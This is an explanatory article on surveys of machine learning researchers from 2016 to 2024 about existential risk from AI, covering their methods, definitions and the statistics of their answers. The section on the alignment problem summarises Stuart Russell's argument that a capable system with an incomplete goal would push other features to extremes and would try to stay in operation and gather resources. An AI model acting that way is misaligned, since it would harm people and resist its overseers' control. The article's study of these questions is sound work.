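# What machine learning researchers thought about existential risk from AI: the surveys of 2021 and 2022

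## The surveys, their dates and their basic terms

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI systems will wipe out humanity or permanently strip it of power over its future. Machine learning researchers build AI systems that learn from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. In four studies between 2019 and 2022, some of them answered questions about advanced AI and its dangers, including how likely they thought a catastrophe was, whether they wanted more work on making AI safe, and whether they had come across the arguments for concern.

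The public debate did not show whether the people building AI systems shared the worry about existential risk. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that some people feared the arrival, within a few decades, of machines far more capable than humans, while others ignored the idea or called it science fiction. The two philosophers sent a questionnaire to four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 to find out what they thought. By 2016 there was a perception that concern had become mainstream among AI researchers. AI Impacts, a research project on the effects of advanced AI, pointed out in its *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) that a listener could not tell whether public statements came from "a loud minority or the vocal tip of an opinion iceberg". A survey can address this problem by asking people who have not volunteered a view.

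One reason to survey machine learning researchers is that they can act on what they believe. In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) cite Project Maven, Google's computer vision work for the US Department of Defense. More than 3,000 Google employees signed a petition against it in 2018, and the company decided not to renew the contract. Researchers may also know something about the danger itself, but this is a weaker reason to survey them. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) caution that leading experts in a subject do not necessarily make the best forecasts about it, so a survey can measure researchers' opinions well and still be a poor guide to the size of the risk.

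### Who counts as a researcher

All four studies used conferences to find participants. Machine learning researchers publish much of their most important work in conference papers rather than journal articles. Other researchers review each submission, and the conference organisers use the reviews to decide whether to accept it. Two of the most prestigious conferences are the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS, called NIPS until 2018) and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Both are held every year; in 2018, ICML was in July and NeurIPS in December. The papers from a given year's conferences provide a convenient list of active researchers, and many include an email address.

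Natural language processing (NLP) is the branch of the field that deals with human language, in tasks such as translation, question answering and text generation. It has its own conferences under the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), including the annual ACL meeting, EMNLP and NAACL. Some researchers also publish at general machine learning conferences. In 2022, NLP was the branch closest to large language models, the systems that had revived talk of general-purpose AI.

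Drawing on author lists has a cost. An engineer who builds AI products at a company and seldom publishes will hardly appear on them.

### The baseline of 2016

Most of the later questions come from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* by Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017). They wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published at the 2015 NeurIPS and ICML conferences, and 352 answered between 3 May and 28 June 2016. They had developed the questions in interviews with machine learning researchers, and each respondent saw only a random subset.

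In much of the questionnaire, respondents estimated when machines would be able to fold laundry, write a bestseller, or outdo people at everything. The parts relevant to existential risk were shorter. In one, respondents assumed that machines would some day be better than humans at every task, and divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". In another, they rated on a five-point scale how much society should prioritise research on reducing the risks of AI. They also read a short argument for why advanced AI might be dangerous and judged whether it pointed to an important problem.

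### The four studies

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, co-authors of the 2016 survey, ran the next one in 2019 with a largely new team and reworded many of the questions. They wrote to authors from the 2018 conferences and again to the 352 respondents of 2016, of whom 84 replied. They published the answers on governance and safety in 2021, and the forecasts and the answers on good and bad outcomes in 2022.

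In AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), Katja Grace, the lead author of the 2016 paper, and Ben Weinstein-Raun deliberately repeated the 2016 survey with authors from the 2021 conferences. They kept nearly all the questions unchanged and added a few about extinction. Some of the same people worked on the 2016, 2019 and 2022 surveys, so agreement among the three is weaker evidence than agreement among surveys by unrelated teams would be.

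Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) modelled the NLP survey, reported in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, on the PhilPapers Surveys, in which philosophers poll one another on disputed questions in their field. Respondents agreed or disagreed with about thirty statements about NLP, on topics from peer review to carbon footprints. Four were about major risks and artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI as versatile as a person.

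Vael Gates interviewed 97 researchers individually instead of using a questionnaire. Gates chose 92 of them at random from submissions to the 2021 NeurIPS and ICML conferences and found the other five through recommendations. *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, which accompanied the first eleven transcripts released, describes the method. Gates cold-emailed researchers, paid them to take part, and spoke to them on Zoom for 40 to 60 minutes, with prepared questions and room to follow up. During the interviews, Gates presented reasons for concern and recorded how people responded. Gates gave the first findings in a talk at Stanford's institute for human-centred AI on 1 June 2022 (Stanford HAI, *HAI Weekly Seminar with Vael Gates*, 2022), and the full analysis followed in 2023.

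| Study | Who ran it | Fieldwork | Publication | Whom they approached | Answers | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 survey | Zhang and colleagues | 16 September to 13 October 2019; a corrected form for part of the sample, 10 to 14 March 2020 | 2021 and 2022 | Authors at NeurIPS and ICML 2018, plus the respondents of 2016 | 524, of varying completeness; 373 on good and bad outcomes | Catastrophe; priority of safety research; familiarity with safety research |
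| 2022 interviews | Vael Gates | February and March 2022 | June 2022 (first findings), 2023 (full analysis) | People with 2021 submissions to NeurIPS or ICML, plus five by recommendation | 97 | Familiarity with AI safety and alignment; reactions to the arguments; willingness to work on the problem |
| NLP survey | Michael and colleagues | May to June 2022 | 2022 | Active NLP researchers | 480, of whom 327 had at least two recent papers at ACL conferences | Catastrophe; whether AGI should be a priority for the field |
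| 2022 AI Impacts survey | AI Impacts | 12 June to 3 August 2022 | August 2022 | Authors at NeurIPS and ICML 2021 | 738, some partial | Catastrophe; priority of safety research; judgements of arguments printed in the survey |

The last column leaves out some differences. A respondent may have heard of safety research without knowing the arguments behind it, and one who judges a written argument may be reading it for the first time. Only the interviews provide much information on both points.

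### When people actually answered

Publication dates are misleading here. *Forecasting AI Progress* reports answers given mainly in the autumn of 2019, although its manuscript is dated 10 June 2022. AI Impacts began accepting answers to its own survey two days after that date, so comparing the two as "the 2022 results" means comparing opinions almost three years apart. The 2021 paper on governance and safety also reports answers given mainly in the autumn of 2019.

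In 2019 the language model in the news was GPT-2, which its maker, OpenAI, released in stages for fear of misuse. GPT-3 arrived in 2020. It could write passable prose, translate, and produce some working code from a written request, and by early 2022 Gates was using it in the interviews as an example of how far AI had come. The respondents of 2019, and those who filled in the corrected form in March 2020, answered before GPT-3 was released. Some of their forecasts were out of date before they were published. In aggregate, the respondents gave a 50% chance that AI would beat professional game testers across the full set of Atari games by 2024. According to Zhang and colleagues, the AI company DeepMind published a system that met this standard in March 2020.

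All four studies ended before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. They record what researchers thought when advanced AI was still mostly a topic for specialists.

### Existential risk, HLMI and alignment

In 2022, AI Impacts gave its respondents the most exact wording for existential risk in any of these surveys: "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Disempowerment covers futures in which people survive but no longer decide what happens to them. The word "permanent" excludes a disaster that kills millions but from which humanity recovers.

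Other questions used looser or lower thresholds. The wording "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" gives extinction only as an example, so respondents had to decide what else counted. The threshold in the NLP survey was a catastrophe at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war, which humanity might survive. Percentages from these questions are therefore not interchangeable.

Many of the questions are about a hypothetical technology called high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Müller and Bostrom had defined it as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Grace and colleagues used a stricter definition, under which HLMI exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". AI Impacts kept this wording in 2022. Respondents were to ignore tasks where being human is an advantage, such as serving on a jury,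 and to consider what machines could do, regardless of how society chose to use them.

Zhang and colleagues gave their main sample a weaker definition of "human-level machine intelligence", which requires only that machines perform more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The 2016 respondents they contacted again got the old definition, and the paper uses the abbreviation HLMI for both. Machines that wrote better software and contracts than the typical programmer or lawyer, but cost ten times as much and could not cut hair, could well satisfy the 2019 definition. They would fail the 2016 definition both because they cost more than human workers and because they could not cut hair.

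Respondents had to assume that HLMI will exist when they answered the question about good and bad outcomes, so the risk figures from that question are conditional. A researcher who thinks there is a 50% chance that HLMI ever arrives, and a 10% chance that it turns out extremely badly if it does, would enter 10% in the survey, even though her overall probability of disaster by that route is 0.5 × 0.1, or 5%. The wording about extinction and disempowerment that AI Impacts added in 2022 does not include this assumption and refers to "future AI advances".

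The other two studies used the term AGI instead of HLMI and left it vague. Michael and colleagues deliberately did not define it, because any definition would have drawn objections, and told respondents to answer according to how they thought the community should use the term. Gates described AGI as very general systems, perhaps able to replace all current human jobs.

The alignment problem is the difficulty of making an AI system pursue what people actually want and not a flawed statement of it. Respondents in 2016 and 2022 read an argument about this problem by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. Suppose a system can affect *n* features of a situation, but the goal its designers wrote down mentions only *k* of them, with *k* smaller than *n*. Russell argues that the system will push any of the other features to an extreme if doing so helps even slightly with the ones in the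 goal. For example, a powerful system given the goal of raising a factory's output and lowering its costs would pollute the river next door if that helped, because the goal doesn't mention the river. He compares this to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. Russell also claims that a sufficiently capable system will try to stay in operation and gather resources, because both help with almost any task.

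Gates gave a more everyday example, an AI chief executive told to maximise profit, try not to exploit people, keep enough money in the bank and avoid side effects. A human manager roughly understands what that means, but it is hard to turn "exploit" and "side effects" into a formula that a machine can optimise. Work on this problem is one part of AI safety research, a broader term that the survey organisers defined in different ways.

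### Median and mean

Headlines about these surveys often rest on a single percentage, which depends heavily on whether it is a median or a mean. Suppose five researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 0%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 54%. The median, or middle answer, is 5%, while the mean, the sum divided by five, is 14%. If the highest answer were 94% instead of 54%, the mean would rise to 22% and the median would still be 5%.

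The five people are invented, but their averages match the real ones for that outcome in 2022, when AI Impacts found a median of 5% and a mean of 14%. The median is the middle researcher's answer, so it doesn't depend on how high the highest answers are. The mean includes every answer, so a small group with very high numbers can raise it a lot. Each respondent's probabilities for the five outcomes had to add up to 100%, and the means do too, apart from rounding. The five medians of 2022 add up to only 60%, so together they cannot be a typical researcher's forecast.

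## How probable researchers thought an extremely bad outcome was

The headline figure from these surveys, a 5% chance of something as bad as human extinction, comes from a question about the long-run effect of HLMI on humanity. In 2022 AI Impacts told respondents to assume that HLMI would exist at some point, and to divide 100% among five possible effects. The best was "extremely good", with rapid growth in human flourishing as its example, and the worst was "extremely bad", with human extinction as its example. Between them came "on balance good", "more or less neutral" and "on balance bad".

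The 2016 respondents were asked the same question. Zhang and colleagues asked nearly the same one in 2019, though most of their respondents had read the weaker definition of HLMI.

The question sets no deadline and doesn't specify a cause, so the answers don't show how respondents thought an extremely bad outcome would happen. A researcher who fears that a dictator will use HLMI to rule forever, one who fears that nobody will be able to control the machines, and one who expects HLMI to start a war would all put their probability on "extremely bad".

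The median probability that respondents gave to the worst outcome was 5% in 2016, 2% in 2019 and 5% in 2022. The mean rose from 9% in 2016 to 14% in 2022. The 2019 medians below come from 373 people. The 2022 figures come from 559 of that survey's 738 respondents, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), which covers the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

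| Outcome | Mean, 2016 | Mean, 2022 | Median, 2019 | Median, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 27% | 24% | 20% | 10% |
| On balance good | 30% | 26% | 27% | 20% |
| More or less neutral | 20% | 18% | 16% | 15% |
| On balance bad | 14% | 17% | 10% | 10% |
| Extremely bad | 9% | 14% | 2% | 5% |
| Total | 100% | 99% | 75% | 60% |

On average, respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones in both years for which the table has means, but the gap was smaller in 2022. In 2016, they gave the two good outcomes a combined probability of 57% and the two bad ones 23%. In 2022, they gave them 50% and 31%.

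The 2019 median of 2% is lower than the other medians, and the weaker definition is an obvious possible explanation. Machines that match the median worker at most paid tasks sound less dangerous than machines that beat everyone at everything. Zhang and colleagues could check this because the people they contacted again from 2016 had read the old definition. They found no significant difference in overall outlook between the two groups and pooled the answers. But this check was weak. The smaller group had at most 84 people, and the comparison used a score that combines all five outcomes, so it could easily have missed a difference confined to the worst outcome. It is unclear whether the definition explains the 2%, so it would be rash to conclude that researchers became less worried after 2016 and then more worried again.

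### Why the medians add up to 60%

The 2022 medians add up to only 60% because each is the middle answer for a single outcome, and respondents disagreed about which outcome was likely. The missing 40% is not probability that respondents left unassigned.

For example, suppose three researchers divide 100% among good, neutral and bad outcomes. The first puts 80% on good, the second 80% on neutral and the third 80% on bad, and each puts 10% on each of the other two. Every outcome then has the answers 10%, 10% and 80%, so each median is 10% and the three medians add up to 30%. The means are about 33% each and add up to 100%.

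The real 2022 answers had roughly this shape. The mean was higher than the median for all five outcomes. The gap was widest at the two extremes, at 14 points for "extremely good" and 9 for "extremely bad", compared with 3 for "more or less neutral". One would expect this if some respondents put most of their 100% on an extremely good outcome, others put most of it on an extremely bad one, and the majority put fairly little on either.

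### How the median stood still while the mean rose

Picture the respondents of 2022 as 100 people standing in a line, in order of the probability they gave to the worst outcome. According to AI Impacts, 25% of respondents gave it no chance at all and 48% gave it at least 10%. A later post, AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023), adds that 9% gave it at least 50%. That is enough to fill in the line:

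- 25 people gave 0%
- 27 gave more than 0% but less than 10%
- 39 gave at least 10% but less than 50%
- 9 gave 50% or more

The median answer was 5%, and it would have been the same however far above 50% the highest answers were. The mean depends much more on the nine in every hundred respondents who gave 50% or more. If they had all given exactly 50%, their answers would account for 4.5 of the mean's 14 percentage points, or about a third, and higher answers would add to that. In 2016, only three in every hundred respondents gave the worst outcome 50% or more. If six answers in every hundred changed from 5% to 80%, the mean would rise by 0.06 × 75, or 4.5 points, which is nearly all of the actual rise from 9% to 14%. The median would not change as long as the middle answer was still 5%.

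The median can hold steady while the mean rises, and the most likely explanation for the change is that the very worried minority grew. Individual researchers may not have changed their minds, since the two surveys drew on conferences six years apart, and by the second the field was larger and many of its members were new.

Nine percent of researchers thought an extremely bad outcome was at least as likely as not. As AI Impacts points out in the same post, the 5% figure does not mean that 5% of researchers expect a disaster.

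A median can also make opinion look more stable than it is. Survey respondents often choose round numbers such as 5% or 10%, so the median tends to stay at one of these values until enough people change their answers, and then jump to the next. In 2022, 52% of respondents gave the worst outcome a probability below 10%. If three in every hundred respondents had moved from below 10% to exactly 10%, the median would have doubled to 10%, while the mean would have risen by less than a third of a percentage point.

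The median also exaggerates how much less hopeful respondents became. The median probability for an "extremely good" outcome was 20% in both 2016 and 2019 and 10% in 2022, which looks like a much bigger change than any in the estimates for the worst outcome. But the mean for "extremely good" fell only from 27% to 24% between 2016 and 2022.

### A single score for the whole outlook

Zhang and colleagues wanted to compare 2019 with 2016 across all five outcomes at once, so they calculated an expected value. The method is to give each outcome a number of points, multiply the points by the probability, and add up the results. On their scale "on balance good" is worth 1 and "more or less neutral" is worth 0. Extending the scale evenly, from +2 for the best outcome to −2 for the worst, reproduces the figure they report for 2016:

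(2 × 0.27) + (1 × 0.30) + (0 × 0.20) − (1 × 0.14) − (2 × 0.09) = 0.52

They report 0.59 for 2019, a little over halfway from neutral to "on balance good". The difference from 2016 has a p-value of 0.08, which means that if researchers in both years had held the same views on average, a gap at least this large would still occur by chance about 8 times in 100. That is above the usual cut-off of 5 in 100, so Zhang and colleagues treat the two results as consistent. They describe their respondents as having a net positive outlook.

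The same sum with the means of 2022 gives a lower figure:

(2 × 0.24) + (1 × 0.26) + (0 × 0.18) − (1 × 0.17) − (2 × 0.14) = 0.29

The published means are rounded to whole percentages, which could shift this result by at most 0.03 either way, so rounding cannot explain the fall of 0.23 since 2016. That fall is about three times the difference between 2016 and 2019. The higher mean for "extremely bad" accounts for 0.10 of it, lower probabilities for the two good outcomes together account for another 0.10, and "on balance bad" accounts for the remaining 0.03.

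The score is convenient for comparing years, but its point values are a questionable choice. They make human extinction exactly twice as bad as a future that is "on balance bad", and they let good and bad outcomes cancel. For example, a researcher who gives a 60% chance to an extremely good outcome, 20% to an on balance good one and 20% to an extremely bad one scores 1.2 + 0.2 − 0.4 = 1. A colleague who is certain that HLMI will be "on balance good" also scores 1, despite seeing no chance of something like extinction.

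Whether researchers are optimistic on balance depends on the score given to the worst outcome, which is −2 here. In 2022 the other four outcomes contribute 0.57 to the average, and the worst has a mean probability of 14%, so the average falls to zero if the worst outcome is scored at about −4 (0.57 divided by 0.14 is 4.1). With the 2016 means, the score would have to be nearly −8. The same 2022 answers therefore give a negative average if extinction is counted as more than about four times as bad as an "on balance bad" future.

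An optimist could fairly reply that a flourishing civilisation might be worth far more than +2. If the best and worst outcomes get equal and opposite points, the 2022 total stays positive however many points that is, because respondents on average gave 24% to the best outcome and 14% to the worst. The disagreement is therefore about whether extinction would be worse than lasting flourishing would be good, which is a question about values that the respondents' probabilities don't answer.

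### What "extremely bad" covers

Katja Grace, who led the AI Impacts surveys, lists the vagueness of the category "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" among their limitations in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on their methods. She thinks literal extinction may account for only a small share of the probability given to this category. Some respondents wrote about other risks in their comments, and in her experience AI researchers often voice more concern about other problems.

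In 2023 AI Impacts had guessed that much of this category did refer to disasters on the scale of extinction, because separate questions about extinction or permanent disempowerment had produced medians of 5% and 10%. The two positions are compatible, since a world in which people survive without any power over their future could be a disaster on that scale without being literal extinction. Similar medians are weak evidence for the guess, though, because so many answers fall on 5% or 10% that two questions can share a median even if people had different things in mind. The result can defensibly be summarized as "a 5% chance of an outcome about as bad as extinction", but not as "a 5% chance that everyone dies".

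Another doubt is whether respondents who entered 5% meant it literally. Most of them do not work with very small probabilities, and someone who thinks a catastrophe is barely conceivable might enter a small whole number just to indicate that it is unlikely. Grace replies that someone whose real estimate is one in a million would naturally enter 0% or 1%, and would have no reason to choose 5%. She accepts that many of the 0% and 1% answers may stand for tiny fractions of a percent. Replacing them with those fractions would not change the median and would barely change the mean, because the answers are already close to zero.

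Her reply is a good argument against the idea that respondents write 5% when they mean one in a million. It is less convincing about small differences, because a respondent who means "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out" could write 2% as easily as 5%, and the 2019 median differs from the others by only three points.

### Whether the figures held in 2023

AI Impacts ran the survey again in October 2023, almost a year after the release of ChatGPT. According to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), nearly all the questions were identical to those of 2016 and 2022. AI Impacts invited authors from six publication venues instead of two. Of the 2,778 researchers who took part, 2,704 answered the question about the five outcomes.

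The median probability for the worst outcome was again 5% in 2023, but it was less sensitive to small shifts in the answers than the 2022 median. Grace and colleagues report that 58% of respondents gave the worst outcome a probability of at least 5% and 38% gave it at least 10%. The median therefore falls well inside the 20% who gave at least 5% but less than 10%, and more than one respondent in ten would have had to move to a higher answer to raise it to 10%.

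The mean probability respondents gave to the worst outcome later fell from 14% in 2022 to 9%, the same as in 2016. The share of respondents who gave it at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%.

Grace and colleagues found that respondents from the four new venues and the original two had similar opinions, so the new venues probably don't explain the gap of about 5 points between the two years' means. Luck in who was among the 559 respondents of 2022 is also an unlikely cause. Even if the answers in both years had been as spread out as possible, with everyone at 0% or 100%, the standard error of the difference between the means, which is the typical size of a gap produced by luck alone, would be about 1.6 points. The remaining explanations are that the two years' authors really differed in opinion, or that different kinds of authors chose to answer.

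The average probability of an "extremely good" outcome also fell slightly, so the answers moved towards the middle from both ends rather than simply becoming more optimistic. Researchers did not think an extremely bad outcome was more likely, even though they expected HLMI much sooner. The aggregate date for a 50% chance of HLMI moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey.

In the larger sample, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from HLMI were more likely than bad ones. Yet 48% of these optimists, or about 33% of all respondents, gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Since 58% of all respondents gave it at least 5%, more than half of those who did so expected HLMI to turn out well on balance.

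Among respondents who thought bad outcomes more likely than good ones, 59% gave an extremely good outcome at least a 5% chance. In the whole sample, 64% gave some probability to both extremes, so the field did not divide neatly into those who expected disaster and those who dismissed it. Seniority made little difference to the probability respondents gave the worst outcome.

### The survey of December 2024

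AI Impacts asked researchers its questions again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. It invited people who had published in 2023 at the same six venues. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business news site, reports that 2,052 of the 19,874 invitations received a response, and that 1,580 respondents remained after people invited by mistake were removed.

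The catastrophe figures in Portfolio's account come from the separate questions about extinction and disempowerment, so they cannot extend the series for the five outcomes. On the general version, about the chance that future AI advances cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, the median was 10% and the mean 18.3%. In 2023, the same wording produced a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% from 1,321 answers, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which put the question to an audience at Harvard. Comparing the 18.3% with the 2023 mean of 9% for the five-outcome question would wrongly suggest that the perceived risk had doubled in a year.

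| Chance of extinction or similar disempowerment, general version | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 5% | 10% |
| Mean | 16.2% | 18.3% |

The median doubled, but the mean rose by only about two points, which gives a better idea of the size of the change. AI Impacts used three versions of the extinction question in both years. Across all three, weighted by the number of people who answered each, about 47% of respondents in 2023 put the chance at 10% or more. Portfolio reports that 51% did in 2024. This shift of four or five percentage points was enough to move the median from 5% to 10%.

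That is some evidence of growing concern, but it is weaker than the doubled median suggests. A slightly different mix of respondents could produce a two-point rise in the mean, and the response rate had fallen from 15% in 2023 to 10%. The size of the worried group is harder to explain away. Across the three versions, 26% of respondents in 2024 gave extinction or permanent disempowerment at least a 25% chance. AI Impacts published these answers 21 months after respondents gave them.

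## How the wording changed the answers

In 2022, AI Impacts added two questions about extinction to clarify what respondents meant by an "extremely bad" outcome. The median for one of them reached 10% in December 2024. Both asked about extinction or similar disempowerment, but the general version gave the cause as "future AI advances" and the control version gave it as "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". Respondents typed a percentage into an empty box, and nobody saw both versions. According to AI Impacts, the median was 5% for the general version and 10% for the control version.

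The median for the control version should not be higher than the median for the general one. AI advances could lead to extinction through loss of control, but also through a war fought with AI weapons or a virus that terrorists designed with AI. A researcher who sees a 4% chance of catastrophe from loss of control and a further 3% chance from all other routes should answer 4% to the control version and 7% to the general one. If she thinks the other routes are impossible, her general answer should still be 4%.

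AI Impacts offers two explanations. The first is noise, since different people answered the two versions and the medians could come out in the wrong order by chance even if every individual was consistent. The second is the representativeness heuristic, which means judging how probable something is by how well it matches one's mental picture of such things. A specific story often matches better than a bare description, so it can seem more probable, even though adding details can't make it more likely. For example, people might give a higher number for "an earthquake cracks the dam and the valley floods" than for "the valley floods".

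### Whether luck explains the 10%

Grace and colleagues count 149 answers to the general version in 2022 and 162 to the control version. In groups this small, with so many answers at 5% and 10%, the median can easily shift from one to the other.

The two medians of 2022 are weak evidence that the wording mattered. Suppose that, with either wording, 48% of all researchers would have answered 10% or higher, which is the share who gave the "extremely bad" outcome at least a 10% chance in the same survey. The true median would then be below 10% for both versions. But a random group of 162 would still have a majority at 10% or higher, and so a median of 10%, a little more than one time in four.

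In 2023, AI Impacts asked far more people both versions and added a third, the general version with "within the next 100 years" at the end.

| Cause and deadline | Answers, 2022 | Median, 2022 | Mean, 2022 | Answers, 2023 | Median, 2023 | Mean, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 149 | 5% | 15.7% | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control AI | 162 | 10% | 20.5% | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
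| Future AI advances, within 100 years | not asked | | | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The median of 10% recurred, but only narrowly. Grace and colleagues report that between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents answered 10% or higher, depending on the version of the question. Only the control version had a median of 10%, so the 51.4% must be from that version, which is about 340 of its 661 respondents. If ten of those 340 had answered less than 10%, the median would have dropped below 10%.

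The means are a better test. In 2022 the mean for the control version was 4.8 percentage points higher than for the general version, with a standard error of about 2.7 points. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about 8 times in 100. In 2023 the gap was 3.2 points with a standard error of about 1.2, which chance would produce less than once in 100 times. In both years, the middle half of the answers also covered a wider range for the control version, 29 points compared with 19 for the general version.

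So luck is unlikely to explain the whole difference, and the wording probably did raise the answers, though it is less clear how. The representativeness heuristic would explain it, since the control version supplies a story and the general version leaves respondents to think of one. But some respondents may have read the sentence as a question about what would happen *if* humans could not control AI. Suppose a respondent sees a 20% chance of losing control, and a 50% chance that losing control would end in extinction or disempowerment. His answer should be 0.2 × 0.5, or 10%. If he takes the loss of control as given, he will answer 50% without making any error of probability. The published figures are compatible with either explanation.

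The mean answer to the 100-year version was 1.8 points lower than the mean for the question with no time limit. This is consistent, since a catastrophe within a century can't be more probable than a catastrophe at any time. Taken at face value, the small drop means that respondents placed almost nine tenths of the total risk within the next hundred years, but they may have paid little attention to the deadline.

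In AI Impacts' FAQ, Katja Grace combines the versions using the logical relations between them. If the median researcher gives a catastrophe within 100 years a 5% chance, the median for all time should be at least 5%. Her conclusion, that the median researcher sees at least a 5% chance of something like extinction, holds for every version. The same reasoning applied to the control version would give a minimum of 10%, but the responses of the 1,321 people who answered the general version contradict that, so 5% is the safer number to quote.

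### Whether respondents skipped these questions

AI Impacts received 738 responses in 2022, but only 311 people answered either of the extinction questions. One could conclude that the other 427 thought the subject too silly to answer, and that the medians reflect the views of a worried minority.

The count is low mainly because of the survey's design. AI Impacts wanted to cover many topics in about 15 minutes, so it put most questions to a random fraction of respondents. The rest never saw those questions, so they didn't choose to skip them. The smaller sample makes the results noisier, but because it was chosen at random, it doesn't favour worried or unworried respondents on average.

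The 2023 figures are much easier to check, because nearly everyone received one of the three versions. Together the versions have 2,637 answers from 2,778 respondents, or 95%. Grace reports that an average of 96% of the people who saw a question answered it, excluding demographic questions, written comments and follow-ups that depended on earlier answers. People most often skipped the question about how many years until machines could fully replace AI researchers, but 90% still answered it.

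She also works out the worst case, in which the 5% of people who left before the end were the least worried, and the least worried 5% of those who remained skipped the extinction question. If their answers were added below all the others, the median would move to roughly the 45th percentile of the recorded answers, where the answer is still 5%.

The pattern seems to have continued in the December 2024 survey. *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, an article on the Czech technology site SMARTmania, gives 1,489 answers on extinction or severe disempowerment. It doesn't mention separate versions, but 1,489 is 94% of the 1,580 valid respondents, so the count must cover all the versions.

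Bias from missing answers is harder to rule out for 2022. The 738 responses included partial ones, and the counts don't show how many of the 427 people without an answer to an extinction question never saw one and how many left it blank. Some may well have given up or declined. If those people had been mainly unworried, the 2022 answers would probably have been noticeably higher than those of 2023, when hardly anyone was missing. But the mean for the general version was half a point lower in 2022, and the mean for the control version was only about one point higher. Unless opinion shifted by just enough to hide the effect, missing answers did not distort the 2022 results much.

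Skipping an extinction question is a separate matter from declining the whole survey, which far more people did.

### Dates that depended on the question

Wording had a much larger effect on forecasts of when HLMI would arrive. The 2016, 2019, 2022 and 2023 surveys used two question formats for these forecasts and randomly assigned each respondent to one. In the fixed-probabilities format, respondents gave the number of years until they expected a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI. In the fixed-years format, they gave the chance that HLMI would exist in 10, 20 and, usually, 40 years.

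The two formats measure the same belief. A researcher who thinks there is a 50% chance that HLMI will exist in 20 years should write "20" beside the 50% in one format and "50%" beside the 20 years in the other. To compare the formats, the survey teams fitted a smooth curve of probability rising over time to each person's three points and read off the year at which it reached 50%.

In 2023, researchers who answered in the fixed-probabilities format gave HLMI, in aggregate, a 50% chance of arriving within 17 years. For those who answered in the fixed-years format, the figure was 34 years. The two groups differed only in the question format. Grace and colleagues do not know which format is more accurate, so they give the two equal weight, which produces the headline date of 2047.

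Zhang and colleagues found the same effect in 2019. They report that forecasts were 57% shorter when the question fixed the probabilities than when it fixed the years, but this looks like a slip. Their model predicts the logarithm of the number of years, and the coefficient for the fixed-probabilities format is −0.570. With natural logarithms, the usual kind in such a model, this multiplies the forecast by e^(−0.570), or about 0.57. The forecasts were therefore about 43% shorter.

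Zhang and colleagues warn that this result does not survive a correction for multiple comparisons. Their model has 16 predictors, including gender, citation count and region of study. If none of them had any real effect, and the tests were independent, the chance that at least one would pass the usual 5% cut-off would still be more than half. Holm's correction therefore requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05 divided by the number of tests, which is about 0.003 for 16 tests. The coefficient for the format is 2.9 times its standard error, which gives a p-value of about 0.004, so it narrowly misses the threshold.

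The effect is probably real, although the p-value in Zhang and colleagues' survey fell just short of significance. They assigned the question format at random, which they couldn't do with gender or region, and the 2016 survey had already given them reason to expect shorter timelines when the question fixed the probabilities. The 2022 and 2023 surveys found the same pattern.

The question format also affected whether researchers seemed to have changed their minds. Zhang and colleagues compared the forecasts of 49 people who had answered in both 2016 and 2019, and the aggregate date for a 50% chance of HLMI moved from 2062 to 2076. The shift was not statistically significant overall. When they tested the two formats separately, the change was significant with fixed years (p = 0.03) but not with fixed probabilities (p = 0.86).

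### Tasks and occupations

The gap between HLMI and what AI Impacts calls full automation of labour is even larger. The definition of HLMI is about *tasks*, while full automation of labour applies the same standard, including the focus on what is feasible, to *occupations*. An occupation seems to be made up of tasks. If machines could do every task a surgeon does, it is hard to see what part of the job a human would still do better. HLMI should therefore bring full automation of labour with it, or come very close.

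| Aggregate date for a 50% chance | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI (every task) | 2060 | 2047 |
| Full automation of labour (every occupation) | 2164 | 2116 |

In the 2022 survey, respondents placed full automation of labour 104 years after high-level machine intelligence. The gap was 69 years in the 2023 survey and more than 60 in the 2016 survey. Grace and colleagues call the result surprising and say they don't know the cause.

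Grace and colleagues list some differences between the question about tasks (high-level machine intelligence, or HLMI) and the questions about occupations. Only the HLMI question came with the instruction to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption", so people who expected a war or a collapse could have given later dates for occupations. Some respondents may have thought of physical work when they read about occupations but not when they read about tasks. Some may also have thought of the date when employers would actually replace people, although they were told to ignore this. These suggestions come partly from test sessions with AI researchers and students.

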